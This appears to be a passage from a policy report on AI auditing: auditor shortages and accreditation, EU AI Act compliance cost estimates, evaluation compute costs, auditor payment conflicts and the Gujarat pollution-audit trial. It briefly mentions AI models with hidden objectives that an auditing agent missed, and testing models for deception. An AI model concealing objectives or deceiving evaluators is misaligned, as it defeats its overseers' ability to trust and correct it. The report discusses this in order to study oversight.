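All four arrangements need people who can judge an AI system, and there do not seem to be enough of them. One possible reason *Null Compliance* gives for missing reports is that employers were still looking for an auditor in a new industry. The EU code allows for the same difficulty by making an exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent problems in the field is how to grow auditing organisations quickly without losing quality. Regulators need such people too, as New York's review of 32 companies showed.

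The work is difficult partly because it combines several professions. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. An accountant might accept a meaningless benchmark because the company had documented it perfectly, while a machine learning researcher might build an excellent test but never ask whether the model she received was the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations that lack some of these skills subcontract part of the work or form consortia. In an example Desai gives, bodies from accounting and AI insurance have combined an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

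Customers also have trouble recognising good work, and a company that cannot tell a thorough auditor from a superficial one will tend to choose the cheaper. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commentary from within the trade, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Auditors again stand to benefit from the argument, but it also follows from basic economics.

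Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of the most capable models, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. One team might qualify to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and another to examine how a company protects its model weights. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and staff would wait for a period before moving from an auditor to a company they had audited, or from a company to an auditor. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

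They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The US Congress created that board in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a non-profit organisation that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its standards would need final government approval. Brundage and colleagues also ask companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists to fund public analysis of the quality of the audits. Researchers who test systems in good faith would get some legal protection if they followed established practice.

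Accreditation can worsen a shortage of auditors at first, because strict requirements exclude some of them. It can also favour established firms that are used to the paperwork over a small group of researchers who are better at finding faults. One way to ease the shortage is to let existing notified bodies start on AI while they apply for a new designation, as the EU does. An American programme could give provisional approval to auditors with relevant experience and then inspect their first few reports. That would be riskier than waiting for a complete system, but the six companies must hire auditors by 31 December even if that system isn't ready.

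### Which party should do more

Only developers can test every version before release, look anywhere in the system and fix a fault the same day. A provider that waited for a yearly audit to discover that its tool ranked parents lower would have harmed many applicants by then. Developers will therefore do most of the testing under any arrangement. The danger is that they also choose the test, the threshold and what to publish, as they still largely do for the most capable models.

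Brundage and colleagues argue for giving more of the work to private auditors, partly because they distrust companies' own checks and partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, staff and speed to do the job. A specialist organisation can hire quickly and use what it learns at one developer when it examines the next. But New York already requires independent audits of hiring tools, and the public has learned little about the tools from them. Auditors there could not choose which employers to examine, usually could not see inside the software and had no pass mark to apply.

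Only regulators can fine a company or examine it without its consent. They also answer, at least indirectly, to the people whom the systems affect. But in New York, a city department with legal powers still let most of the visible problems through. This suggests that regulators need technical staff before they need more powers. It does not show that regulators cannot do this work, because it is the record of only one department, enforcing a new law with a complaints line that did not work.

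The most useful change therefore seems to differ from case to case. Outsiders still need the developer's consent for most access to the most capable models, and few people are able to use that access. More auditors, with a legal right of access, would help with both problems. In New York, more auditors would achieve little while employers can quietly decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

The EU partly addresses that problem. A provider that considers its Annex III system too harmless to count as high-risk must document its reasons, register the system and show the assessment to an authority on request. The CV-ranking tool could not use this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. New York could similarly require employers to register every automated hiring tool they use, including those they believe are exempt. City staff could then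 pick 50 of the supposedly exempt tools at random and ask each employer how much weight the score carries.

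## What an assessment costs

Assessing even one AI tool properly requires a budget. The cost has seven parts, which grow in different ways. The euro figures below come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while drafting the AI Act.

| Part of the cost | What it grows with | 2021 estimate |
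|---|---|---|
| Management system | Mostly fixed for each company | €80,100 to €160,100 to set up |
| Work on each system | Number of systems | €10,000 to €30,000 to write up the evidence |
| Outside fees | Hours of review and audit | €300 to €400 an hour |
| Expert time | Number of judgements people must make | €32 an hour for the company's own staff |
| Computing | Number and length of tests | No separate figure |
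| Delay | Months until the product can go on sale | Not estimated |
| Repetition | Changes, and years on the market | €71,400 a year |

The cost of expert time is easy to underestimate. In the hypothetical accuracy test of the CV-ranking tool, three recruiters read each of 8,000 CVs. At two minutes per reading, that takes 800 hours and costs €25,600 at €32 an hour. Renda and colleagues allowed only €10,733 for all the work on accuracy and robustness for an average AI system costing €170,000 to develop. Most specialists at their workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI experts.

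Repeating the test every three months with new CVs would cost €102,400 a year. The provider could reuse the old CVs and judgements for almost nothing, but they would gradually stop resembling current applications, and the developers might tune the tool to the test. Replacing a quarter of the CVs each time would cost €25,600 a year, which seems a reasonable compromise.

People often leave delay out of the cost of an assessment because nobody sends an invoice for it. Renda and colleagues compared their estimates with a French security certificate that costs €25,000 to €35,000 and takes around three months. A company that expected to earn €20,000 a month from a new product would lose or postpone €60,000 of sales over those three months, more than it paid for the certificate.

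### Where the range of €193,000 to €330,000 comes from

The best-known estimate of what the AI Act costs a company is €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system. The range appears in a 2021 study, where it covers more than the management system. It rests largely on interviews with one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees that launches one medical device. Six of the eleven respondents to a workshop survey thought his figures were the most realistic.

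| One-off cost | Company with no management system | Company that already has one |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Train staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Information security system and its audit | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Documents for the auditor | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| **Total that several products can share** | **€180,000–292,550** | **€104,750–137,300** |
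| One product's own file and its review | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
| **Total with one product** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** |

(The original table has its two column headings the wrong way round, but the text around it makes clear which is which.)

For a company with twenty systems, dividing the whole range by twenty gives €9,650 to €16,500 per system. That is too low, because every product needs its own file and review. If $F$ is the cost that products can share, $P$ the cost of one product's file and review, and $n$ the number of products, then

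$$\text{cost per system} = \frac{F}{n} + P$$

A company with twenty systems pays about €22,000 to €52,000 for each. A company with one system pays the full €193,000 to €330,000, six to nine times as much. Most of the saving comes with the first few systems, since with five the cost is already down to about €49,000 to €96,000 each. The real saving is likely to be somewhat smaller, because a management system for twenty products would probably cost more to build than one for a single product.

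Small companies also pay more per employee. Renda and colleagues assumed that about half of the set-up costs are fixed and the rest grow with the number of staff. By their method, a ten-person company with one product would pay about €177,000 to €252,000 in its first year, including upkeep. This comes to about €17,700 to €25,200 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 at a company of 100.

The upkeep of €71,400 a year covers an outside audit (€9,000) and one full-time employee (€62,400). Over five years it comes to €357,000, more than the highest set-up estimate. A company that already had a management system would already be paying for most of this.

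The range doesn't fit the ranking tool well, because the tool's provider can do the conformity assessment itself. Without the outside audits and review, the one-off cost falls to between €124,900 and €224,900. The July 2026 amendment also allows smaller companies a lighter quality system. Renda and colleagues also had to guess at the standard, and assumed that companies would start from ISO 9001, a general quality management standard. Providers can now follow EN 18286, or CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which came out five years after their estimate.

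On the other hand, the study understated some costs by leaving out legal fees and the staff time needed to answer an auditor's criticisms, and its wage rate was probably too low. The range is therefore a fair indication that a first high-risk product costs a small company in the low hundreds of thousands of euros, but it isn't reliable enough to use in a budget.

### The dispute over €400,000

A higher figure made headlines in 2021, when Mueller warned in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a typical small or mid-sized company using a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

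CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the 2021 study, replied that the figure was too high. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggests that Mueller added a year's upkeep of €71,400 to the top of the set-up range. He probably did, but CEPS's own study also adds upkeep to set-up costs, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company of 100 people with no management system and one product.

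€400,000 is therefore a fair summary of the study's worst case, but Mueller was wrong to apply it to a typical company. Moreover, only providers of high-risk systems must have a quality management system, not companies that merely use such systems. Mueller added that the cost would take about 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million, which implies profits of about €1 million. That could be true in the first year, but upkeep would take about 7% in the second.

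The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the management system. According to Khari Johnson's WIRED article *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff had left it out because most companies that make AI systems already have one, and called including it "misleading".

That reason is only partly convincing. In the study, even a company that already has a management system pays €117,750 to €174,800 for the audits, the information security system and the product's own file. Having the management system saves it €75,000 to €155,000, but Renda and colleagues expected small companies to be less likely to have one. An estimate for the whole economy can reasonably leave out what companies already do, but a start-up with its first product needs to know the full amount.

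Mueller's estimate of €31 billion for the whole EU economy is much harder to defend. CEPS traces it to the study's finding that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an average system, which Mueller seems to have applied to all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. Renda and colleagues expected the requirements to cover only about 10% of systems, and they expected companies to be doing some of the work already. Even assuming high growth in AI investment, their yearly estimates for the same period add up to about €4.4 billion, including conformity assessment.

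Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* examines both sides' figures critically and calls the Center for Data Innovation a "high-profile US lobbyist". CEPS also had an interest, since it was defending work that the Commission had paid for. The €31bn figure was still in use in March 2026, when the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE published an article headed *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The high-risk requirements had not yet taken effect.

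### What the Commission expected to save

When the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, it estimated that they would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives the assumptions behind the estimate.

| Proposed change | Main assumption | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each | €222.75 million |
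| Start the high-risk requirements later | Costs would be 34% higher without standards | €68–204 million |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | 55 EU staff do the work of 117 national staff | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each | €2.5 million |
| End registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies save €100 each | €0.15 million |

At least half of the total comes from the first line, which covers staff training and has little to do with assessing systems. The Commission had no measured average for the cost of this training. It had asked signatories of its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies preparing for the Act, what the training duty would cost them. About 36% said up to €10,000 a year, and 8% said more than €100,000. The Commission then chose €1,000, reasoning that large companies were over-represented and that many companies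 would train their staff anyway. Both points are sensible, but neither explains why it chose €1,000 rather than another figure. If the true average were €300, the saving would fall to about €67 million.

The 34% comes from the same survey. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, and 27% a rise of 20 to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Using 80% for the first group and the midpoints for the next two gives

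$$0.20\times 80 + 0.133\times 65 + 0.267\times 35 \approx 34$$

The average is 34% only if everyone who gave no figure expected no increase. Without them it is about 57%, and the saving from the later start rises to between €113 million and €340 million. But these companies had a reason to want a delay, and the Commission applied their guesses to a 2021 cost estimate that was itself a forecast.

The later start could also raise organisations' costs, according to a warning from the company ADC reported in CFOtech UK's *ADC warns EU AI Act delay could raise compliance costs* (2026). The smallest saving in the table will not occur, because the amended Act still requires providers to register systems they consider exempt.

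### Other forecasts, vendors' prices and actual spending

Later forecasts for small companies mostly stay in the hundreds of thousands of euros, but they depend heavily on the method. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, summarises a study that used several methods to estimate compliance costs for the same model company. The researchers estimated about €4 million when they calculated the cost in proportion to the value of the AI market, and €301,200 when they added up the costs of software development and compliance work. The estimate fell to €229,444 if the company used publicly supported innovation hubs and testing facilities.

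*Making digital regulation work* reports a higher recurring cost, starting at about €200,000 a year for small and medium-sized companies. The estimate comes from a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which interviewed 23 AI providers. These providers know their own costs better than an outside economist does, but they would benefit from lighter rules, and the study recommends a delay and subsidies.

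Vendors' figures differ even more. SoftwareSeni's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB* gives €9,500 to €14,500 per high-risk system for a basic conformity assessment that the provider does itself. In *Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance*, on the same software company's website, Wondrasek complains of estimates from €50,000 to €500,000 with no explanation of what they include. These numbers could all be right if the low ones cover a single file and the high ones a new management system. A company selling compliance services can gain from a high figure, which alarms customers, or from a low one, which makes its own offer look affordable. Buyers should ask for the hours, the hourly rate and a list of what the price leaves out.

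Actual spending would be better evidence, but the high-risk requirements for hiring tools start only in December 2027, so no company has yet complied with them for a full year. Most existing records are of voluntary work. AstraZeneca's ethics audit took about 2,000 person-hours, which would cost €64,000 at the study's rate for in-house staff and €800,000 at its top rate for outside reviewers. Amsterdam spent roughly €500,000 on a welfare model that it then abandoned. These cases don't show what complying with the Act would cost, but they suggest that staff time can easily cost more than a certifier's fee.

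### Computing for the most capable models

Recent measured costs are easiest to find for computing. The prices below are from Hugging Face's article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026). They cover AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and so use much more computing than a model that answers one question.

| Test | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service (TAU-bench) | $0.31 to $180 |
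| 50 software faults to repair (SWE-bench Verified Mini) | $4 to $1,600 |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| Reproducing 20 research papers (PaperBench) | about $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | about $40,000 |

The ranges are wide because models differ in price and because the software around a model affects how much text the model reads and writes. Paying more does not always give a better result. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40% right, while another that cost $171 got 42%.

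One run is often not enough to show whether an agent is reliable. In one customer service test, the success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. An auditor checking reliability therefore has to repeat the tests, and eight runs of the nine-by-nine comparison would cost about $320,000.

Stopping a test early can save money but make a model look less capable than it is. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured this effect in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyberattack tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens each. AISI also estimated that the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50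 million.

Suppose an evaluator sets 100 such tasks and the agent uses its full allowance on each. At $15 per million tokens, the input price for the older model Claude Opus 4.1, the total is $3,750 with the smaller allowance and $75,000 with the larger one. Output from that model cost five times as much. Input for the cheapest model in the Hugging Face article cost $0.10 per million tokens. Prices per token tend to fall, but AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large allowance, so thorough tests may not get cheaper.

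Evaluators can save money by using fewer questions. For ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers have cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the known methods reduce it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. These savings help less in audits than in rankings. A hundred well-chosen questions may show which of two models is better, but an auditor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that a model fails no more than once in 10,000 times.

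Sharing results would avoid some of the expense. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for overlapping tests, then publish only a final score. If they published each of the system's answers and the settings used, the next team could spend its money on new tests. An auditor would still want to repeat a sample of the tests, especially if the results came from the developer.

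An investigation can cost much more than a benchmark. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over a period of nineteen days. If all three had worked eight hours a day for all nineteen days, at the €400 an hour that a certifier charges for review, their time would have cost about €182,000. Computing was therefore probably the largest expense, at least at list prices, though it may have cost OpenAI less to supply.

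Public bodies need budgets on this scale to test models themselves. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That money also had to pay for staff and research, so the price of an evaluation can't be worked out from it. The EU's plans are more modest. The Commission's savings estimate assumes that the supervision moved to the AI Office will take 55 full-time staff at €30 an hour, or €3.3 million a year in wages. One comparison of nine models, with eight runs each, would cost nearly a tenth of that.

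### Whether AI auditors lower the price

AI tools can make some work affordable that people could never do by hand. The METR and Redwood investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. If these averaged a million words each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 87,000 hours to read them all, or roughly 50 years of full-time work. At €32 an hour, that would cost €2.8 million. The $400,000 they spent was cheap by comparison, but without AI they would have read a small sample and spent much less.

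Wijk and colleagues worked faster by having agents do most of their analysis, but they call those agents "often-unreliable" and had to spend some of their own time checking the work. Other automated auditors also miss a lot. Anthropic's auditing agent missed a model's hidden objective more often than not, even when researchers pooled the findings of many copies, each of which added to the cost.

The ranking tool shows how a small error rate can make a cheap test unreliable. Suppose the provider replaces the three recruiters with a language model that decides which of the 8,000 applicants are suitable. If each CV and its instructions take 1,000 tokens, reading them all costs about $120 at $15 per million tokens, instead of €25,600. The model misjudges about 5% of suitable applicants and about 5% of unsuitable ones. It correctly identifies 380 of the 400 suitable applicants, but also labels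 380 of the 7,600 unsuitable ones as suitable, so half of its "suitable" labels are wrong.

The ranking tool really puts 92% of suitable applicants in its top 30%. It also has to fill the rest of those places with unsuitable applicants, about 27% of them. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly, the measured recall is

$$\frac{0.92\times 380 + 0.27\times 380}{760} \approx 59\%$$

A good tool would fail the test badly because of a judge that was right 95% of the time.

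The provider can repair most of this by having the three recruiters read only the 760 CVs that the model labelled suitable. That takes 76 hours and costs about €2,400, less than a tenth of the original price. But nobody will look again at the 20 suitable applicants whom the model rejected. If the ranking tool also put those 20 near the bottom, perhaps because both systems score unusual careers too low, the measured recall would be 368 out of 380, or 97%, and the tool would look better than it is. The recruiters should also read a random sample of the rejected CVs. With 20 mistakes among 7,240 rejections, they would need to read about 1,100 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would add about €3,500.

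A more capable AI judge makes fewer mistakes but can cost more than the test itself. Running an agent through PaperBench costs about $8,000 in model fees. Grading its work costs $1,320 with a small model and about $16,600 with a larger one. Automation saves the most when a person can check the result quickly, as with a list of missing signatures or a claim tied to a specific line in a log. It saves much less when the auditor wants to confirm that nothing is wrong, because someone has to search again through everything the AI didn't flag.

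## Who pays, and how payment affects the findings

The provider of the CV-ranking tool would pay those recruiters and usually any outside auditor who checked their work. That seems fair, because the provider expects to earn money from the tool. But the auditor's income then depends on a company that wants a positive report.

### Who pays now

Companies pay for most assessments of ordinary decision systems. The provider pays its engineers and compliance staff, and a notified body if the law requires one. The employer pays for the staff who oversee the tool and, in New York City, for the yearly bias audit.

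For the most capable models, the money comes from more sources. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators generally rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers. They estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on safety evaluations of these models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.

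Some assessors are unpaid, including the volunteers who carry out Z-Inspections. They save the system's owner money, but they have limited time.

When nobody checks a system, the people it harms bear the losses, which don't appear in any assessment budget. If each of the nearly 35,000 parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had lost only €1,000, the total would have been nearly €35 million, about 70 times what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check.

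### Who bears the cost in the end

Whoever pays for an assessment may be able to pass the cost on. Suppose assessment costs the ranking tool's provider €90,000 a year, roughly what the low figures in the EU's 2021 cost study imply for a self-assessed product over five years. The provider has 50 customers, and a large rival with the same costs has 2,000. Both charge each customer €6,000 a year.

| | Small provider | Large rival |
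|---|---|---|
| Assessment cost per customer | €1,800 | €45 |
| Price rise needed to cover it | 30% | 0.75% |

The large rival could add €45 to its price without anyone noticing. If the small provider raised its price by 30%, many customers would leave, so it would probably accept a lower profit or drop the product. If it dropped the product, employers would have fewer tools to choose from, and the rival could raise its price further. Part of the cost would therefore fall on the small provider's owners and staff, and part on customers, even though they are never billed for an audit.

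Brundage and colleagues accept that small start-ups might give up on launching a product if they could not manage even a light audit. Desai warns that very expensive assessments would leave gaps in the market, because small developers could not take part. The public would lose out if a good product were dropped because of paperwork designed for a much larger company, but a hiring tool that its maker can't afford to test may be better left unsold.

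The same argument came up when the NTIA, the US government's adviser on telecommunications and information policy, asked for comments on AI accountability. In NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a US Chamber of Commerce body puts the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a group working on certification calls the cost modest relative to total development costs. Both could be right, because the developer of a leading language model could easily afford a $300,000 audit, but the same audit could ruin a company whose whole product cost less than that to build.

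The NTIA concluded that the costs were manageable and listed ways to reduce them, such as limiting auditors to specific questions instead of handing over all the data, building on the company's internal checks, and offering help with compliance through government or industry associations. These measures would help small companies most, since large ones already have compliance departments.

### What the EU rules add

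In the AI Act's ordinary third-party procedure, the provider chooses a notified body and pays it. For high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises, the European Commission chooses the notified body, but the provider still pays it directly. The July 2026 amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union added this rule as Article 75(1e).

On paper, this separates paying for the assessment from choosing the assessor. A notified body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission rather than the provider. But the article does not set the fee or specify how the Commission must choose. If the Commission accepted the provider's suggestion, most of the benefit would disappear.

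When a company has not complied, Article 75a(1) allows the AI Office to reclaim everything it spent on supervision and enforcement in that case, including staff and technical resources. Taxpayers pay the AI Office's other costs. If the AI Office carried out ten investigations at €300,000 each and found breaches in two, it could recover €600,000 of the €3 million.

The rule spares companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong, but it gives the AI Office a financial incentive to find a breach, because it can recover an investigation's costs only if it does. The Court of Justice can review the AI Office's decisions, which should discourage weak findings. The amendment does not make clear whether the AI Office could reclaim its costs when a case ends in binding commitments.

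### The conflict when the audited company pays

Suppose the ranking tool's provider pays an auditor €50,000 a year and usually keeps its auditors for five years. In the first year, the auditor finds that the tool ranks parents too low. If a harsh report lost her the client, she would lose €200,000 in future fees. A contract that forbids payment by result protects her first-year fee, but not the fees for the next four years. Brundage and colleagues make the same point, and add that the resulting bias may be unconscious.

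When providers choose and pay their auditors, the published findings can be skewed even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five honest auditors differ in how strictly they define a serious fault. If providers ask around and hire the most lenient, the published reports will be lenient. One comment to the NTIA argued that if the market affected the quality of audits at all, it would probably reward lax ones.

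A common safeguard is to limit how much an auditor may earn from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Such limits are hard to apply to auditors of the most capable models because so few companies develop them. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get nearly 17% of its income from each. With equal fees, it would need at least seven clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. Taking on ordinary companies would help, provided the auditor remained good at the specialised work.

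Auditors can have financial ties to developers besides fees. Many of the people who know these models best used to work for the developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed theirs. This is a compromise, because a ban on all shareholders might leave too few qualified people.

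### Evaluators who take no fee

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on them for access to their models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily, and that evaluators may hold back criticism because they need access to future models. Concern about losing access affected some decisions in METR's unpaid investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

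A non-profit that loses access could also lose donors, who support it because it can examine models that others can't. If most of its donors gave money because they feared disasters caused by AI, a long series of reassuring reports might also make fundraising harder. This pressure works in the opposite direction from a developer's, but the two don't necessarily cancel out.

Changing who pays evaluators would do little about the pressure they face because developers control access to the models. A developer could refuse to invite an evaluator back whether the evaluator's income came from fees, donations or taxes. To solve that problem, the evaluator needs a legal right to examine the model, or the developer needs to give up control over who evaluates it next.

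### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (roughly $200 to $300). Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

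The researchers randomly divided 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, into two groups. About half kept the ordinary system, and the others got a new one.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees, by negotiation | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
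| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings |

Auditors knew that their readings might be re-checked, but not when. Half of the re-checks took place within ten days of the audit visit. Each reading had a 20% chance of being re-checked, so if the draws were independent, an auditor who falsified five readings had about a one-in-three chance ($0.8^5 \approx 33\%$) that none of them would be re-checked. With ten false readings, the chance fell to 11%.

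Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed the plant within the legal limit. Under the new system, that share was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the ordinary system had found 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when the true figure was 59%.

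Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. This largely rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest people.

The plants also reduced their pollution. A survey about six months after the last audit visits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower under the new system. J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

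The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honest reporting. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group also enlarged the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

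The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

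The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and skip the work if nobody re-checked it, and a randomly chosen auditor could not afford to do the work if the fee were too low. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

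Gujarat then made part of the system permanent. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors to plants at random since 2015, and the plants still pay, but at a fixed price. They can therefore no longer choose their auditor or bargain over what they pay.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful finding for AI may be that Gujarat's existing safeguards had failed. On paper, its ordinary system required qualified teams and recertification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and made dishonest auditors liable to lose their licence. Proposals for AI auditing include many similar rules. Accreditation and rotation may still be worth having, but nearly three in ten readings were false in Gujarat even with both in place.

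The low prices are also a warning that auditors may be skipping tests. In Gujarat, an audit often cost less than taking the measurements it was supposed to contain. A company buying an audit of an AI agent could likewise compare the price with the cost of the tests. One run of the PaperBench test costs about $9,500 in computing, so nobody could honestly include it in a $5,000 audit without a subsidy.

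Re-checking carries over best to AI audits where two auditors should get the same answer. New York's bias audits are a good example, because the auditor applies a set formula to data about past applicants, and a second auditor with the same data should get exactly the same ratio. Pollution is harder to re-check because a factory can change how much it pollutes within ten days. The city could assign auditors at random, fix the fee and have someone else repeat one audit in five. This would stop employers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it would not affect employers who decide that the law does not cover their tool.

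Rewarding accuracy would be harder in an audit of a developer's safety culture or emergency plans, because two careful auditors might disagree and no instrument could settle which was right. If an auditor's bonus depended on agreeing with the re-checker, she would have a reason to write what she expected the re-checker to write. Parts of the audit could still qualify for a bonus, such as rerunning a sample of the tests or tracing a sample of log entries.

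Random assignment is also harder when there are few auditors and few companies. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, which all did fairly similar work. An auditor may need weeks to learn how an AI developer trains and releases its models, and a yearly draw would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. The draw should also include only auditors qualified for the task, so that a specialist in biological weapons is not assigned to inspect a data centre's security.

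Finally, the plants had a reason to respond, because the reports went to a regulator that could shut them down. The White House accord has no penalties, and its auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's board. Better incentives for auditors could make the findings more accurate without changing how the company responds to them.

### A levy in practice: the Digital Services Act

The EU already charges some technology companies for their own supervision. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, with stricter rules for services that about 10% of the EU's population visits each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

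These companies must commission and pay for an independent audit every year, and they also pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee. The DSA forbids audit fees that depend on the result and bars auditors that have recently sold the company related services. But the company still chooses its auditor, so a conflict of interest remains. This now matters for AI too, because the July 2026 amendment published in the Official Journal of the European Union makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point for checking AI systems inside such services.

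The supervisory fee works differently, because the Commission both sets and spends it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that the Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025 to cover its 2026 costs, and that every company paid on time. For 2025, the Commission had forecast costs of €58.2 million but spent €42.6 million, largely because it hired staff later than planned and spent less on operations. It will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its 2027 costs.

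In 2025, the DSA fee paid for about 138 full-time-equivalent staff at €21.2 million, or roughly €153,000 each with overheads. The Commission estimated that the supervision moved to the AI Office would take 55 staff and cost €3.3 million, or €60,000 each. At the DSA rate, they would cost about €8.4 million, so a levy based on the Commission's estimate would leave the AI Office short of money from the start.

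#### The court cases

The Commission divides the fee among services by their average number of monthly users. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Meta and TikTok had each challenged their first fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting those fees.

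The companies won on a point of procedure. According to *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgments, the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the decisions addressed to each company, but should have put it in a delegated act, a more formal type of general rule. The judges found no error in the duty to pay, so they left the fees in place for up to twelve months after the judgments became final to give the Commission time to correct the method.

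MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission appealed. By the end of March 2026, eleven cases were in progress, six of them about the fees for 2025. Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando had joined the litigation.

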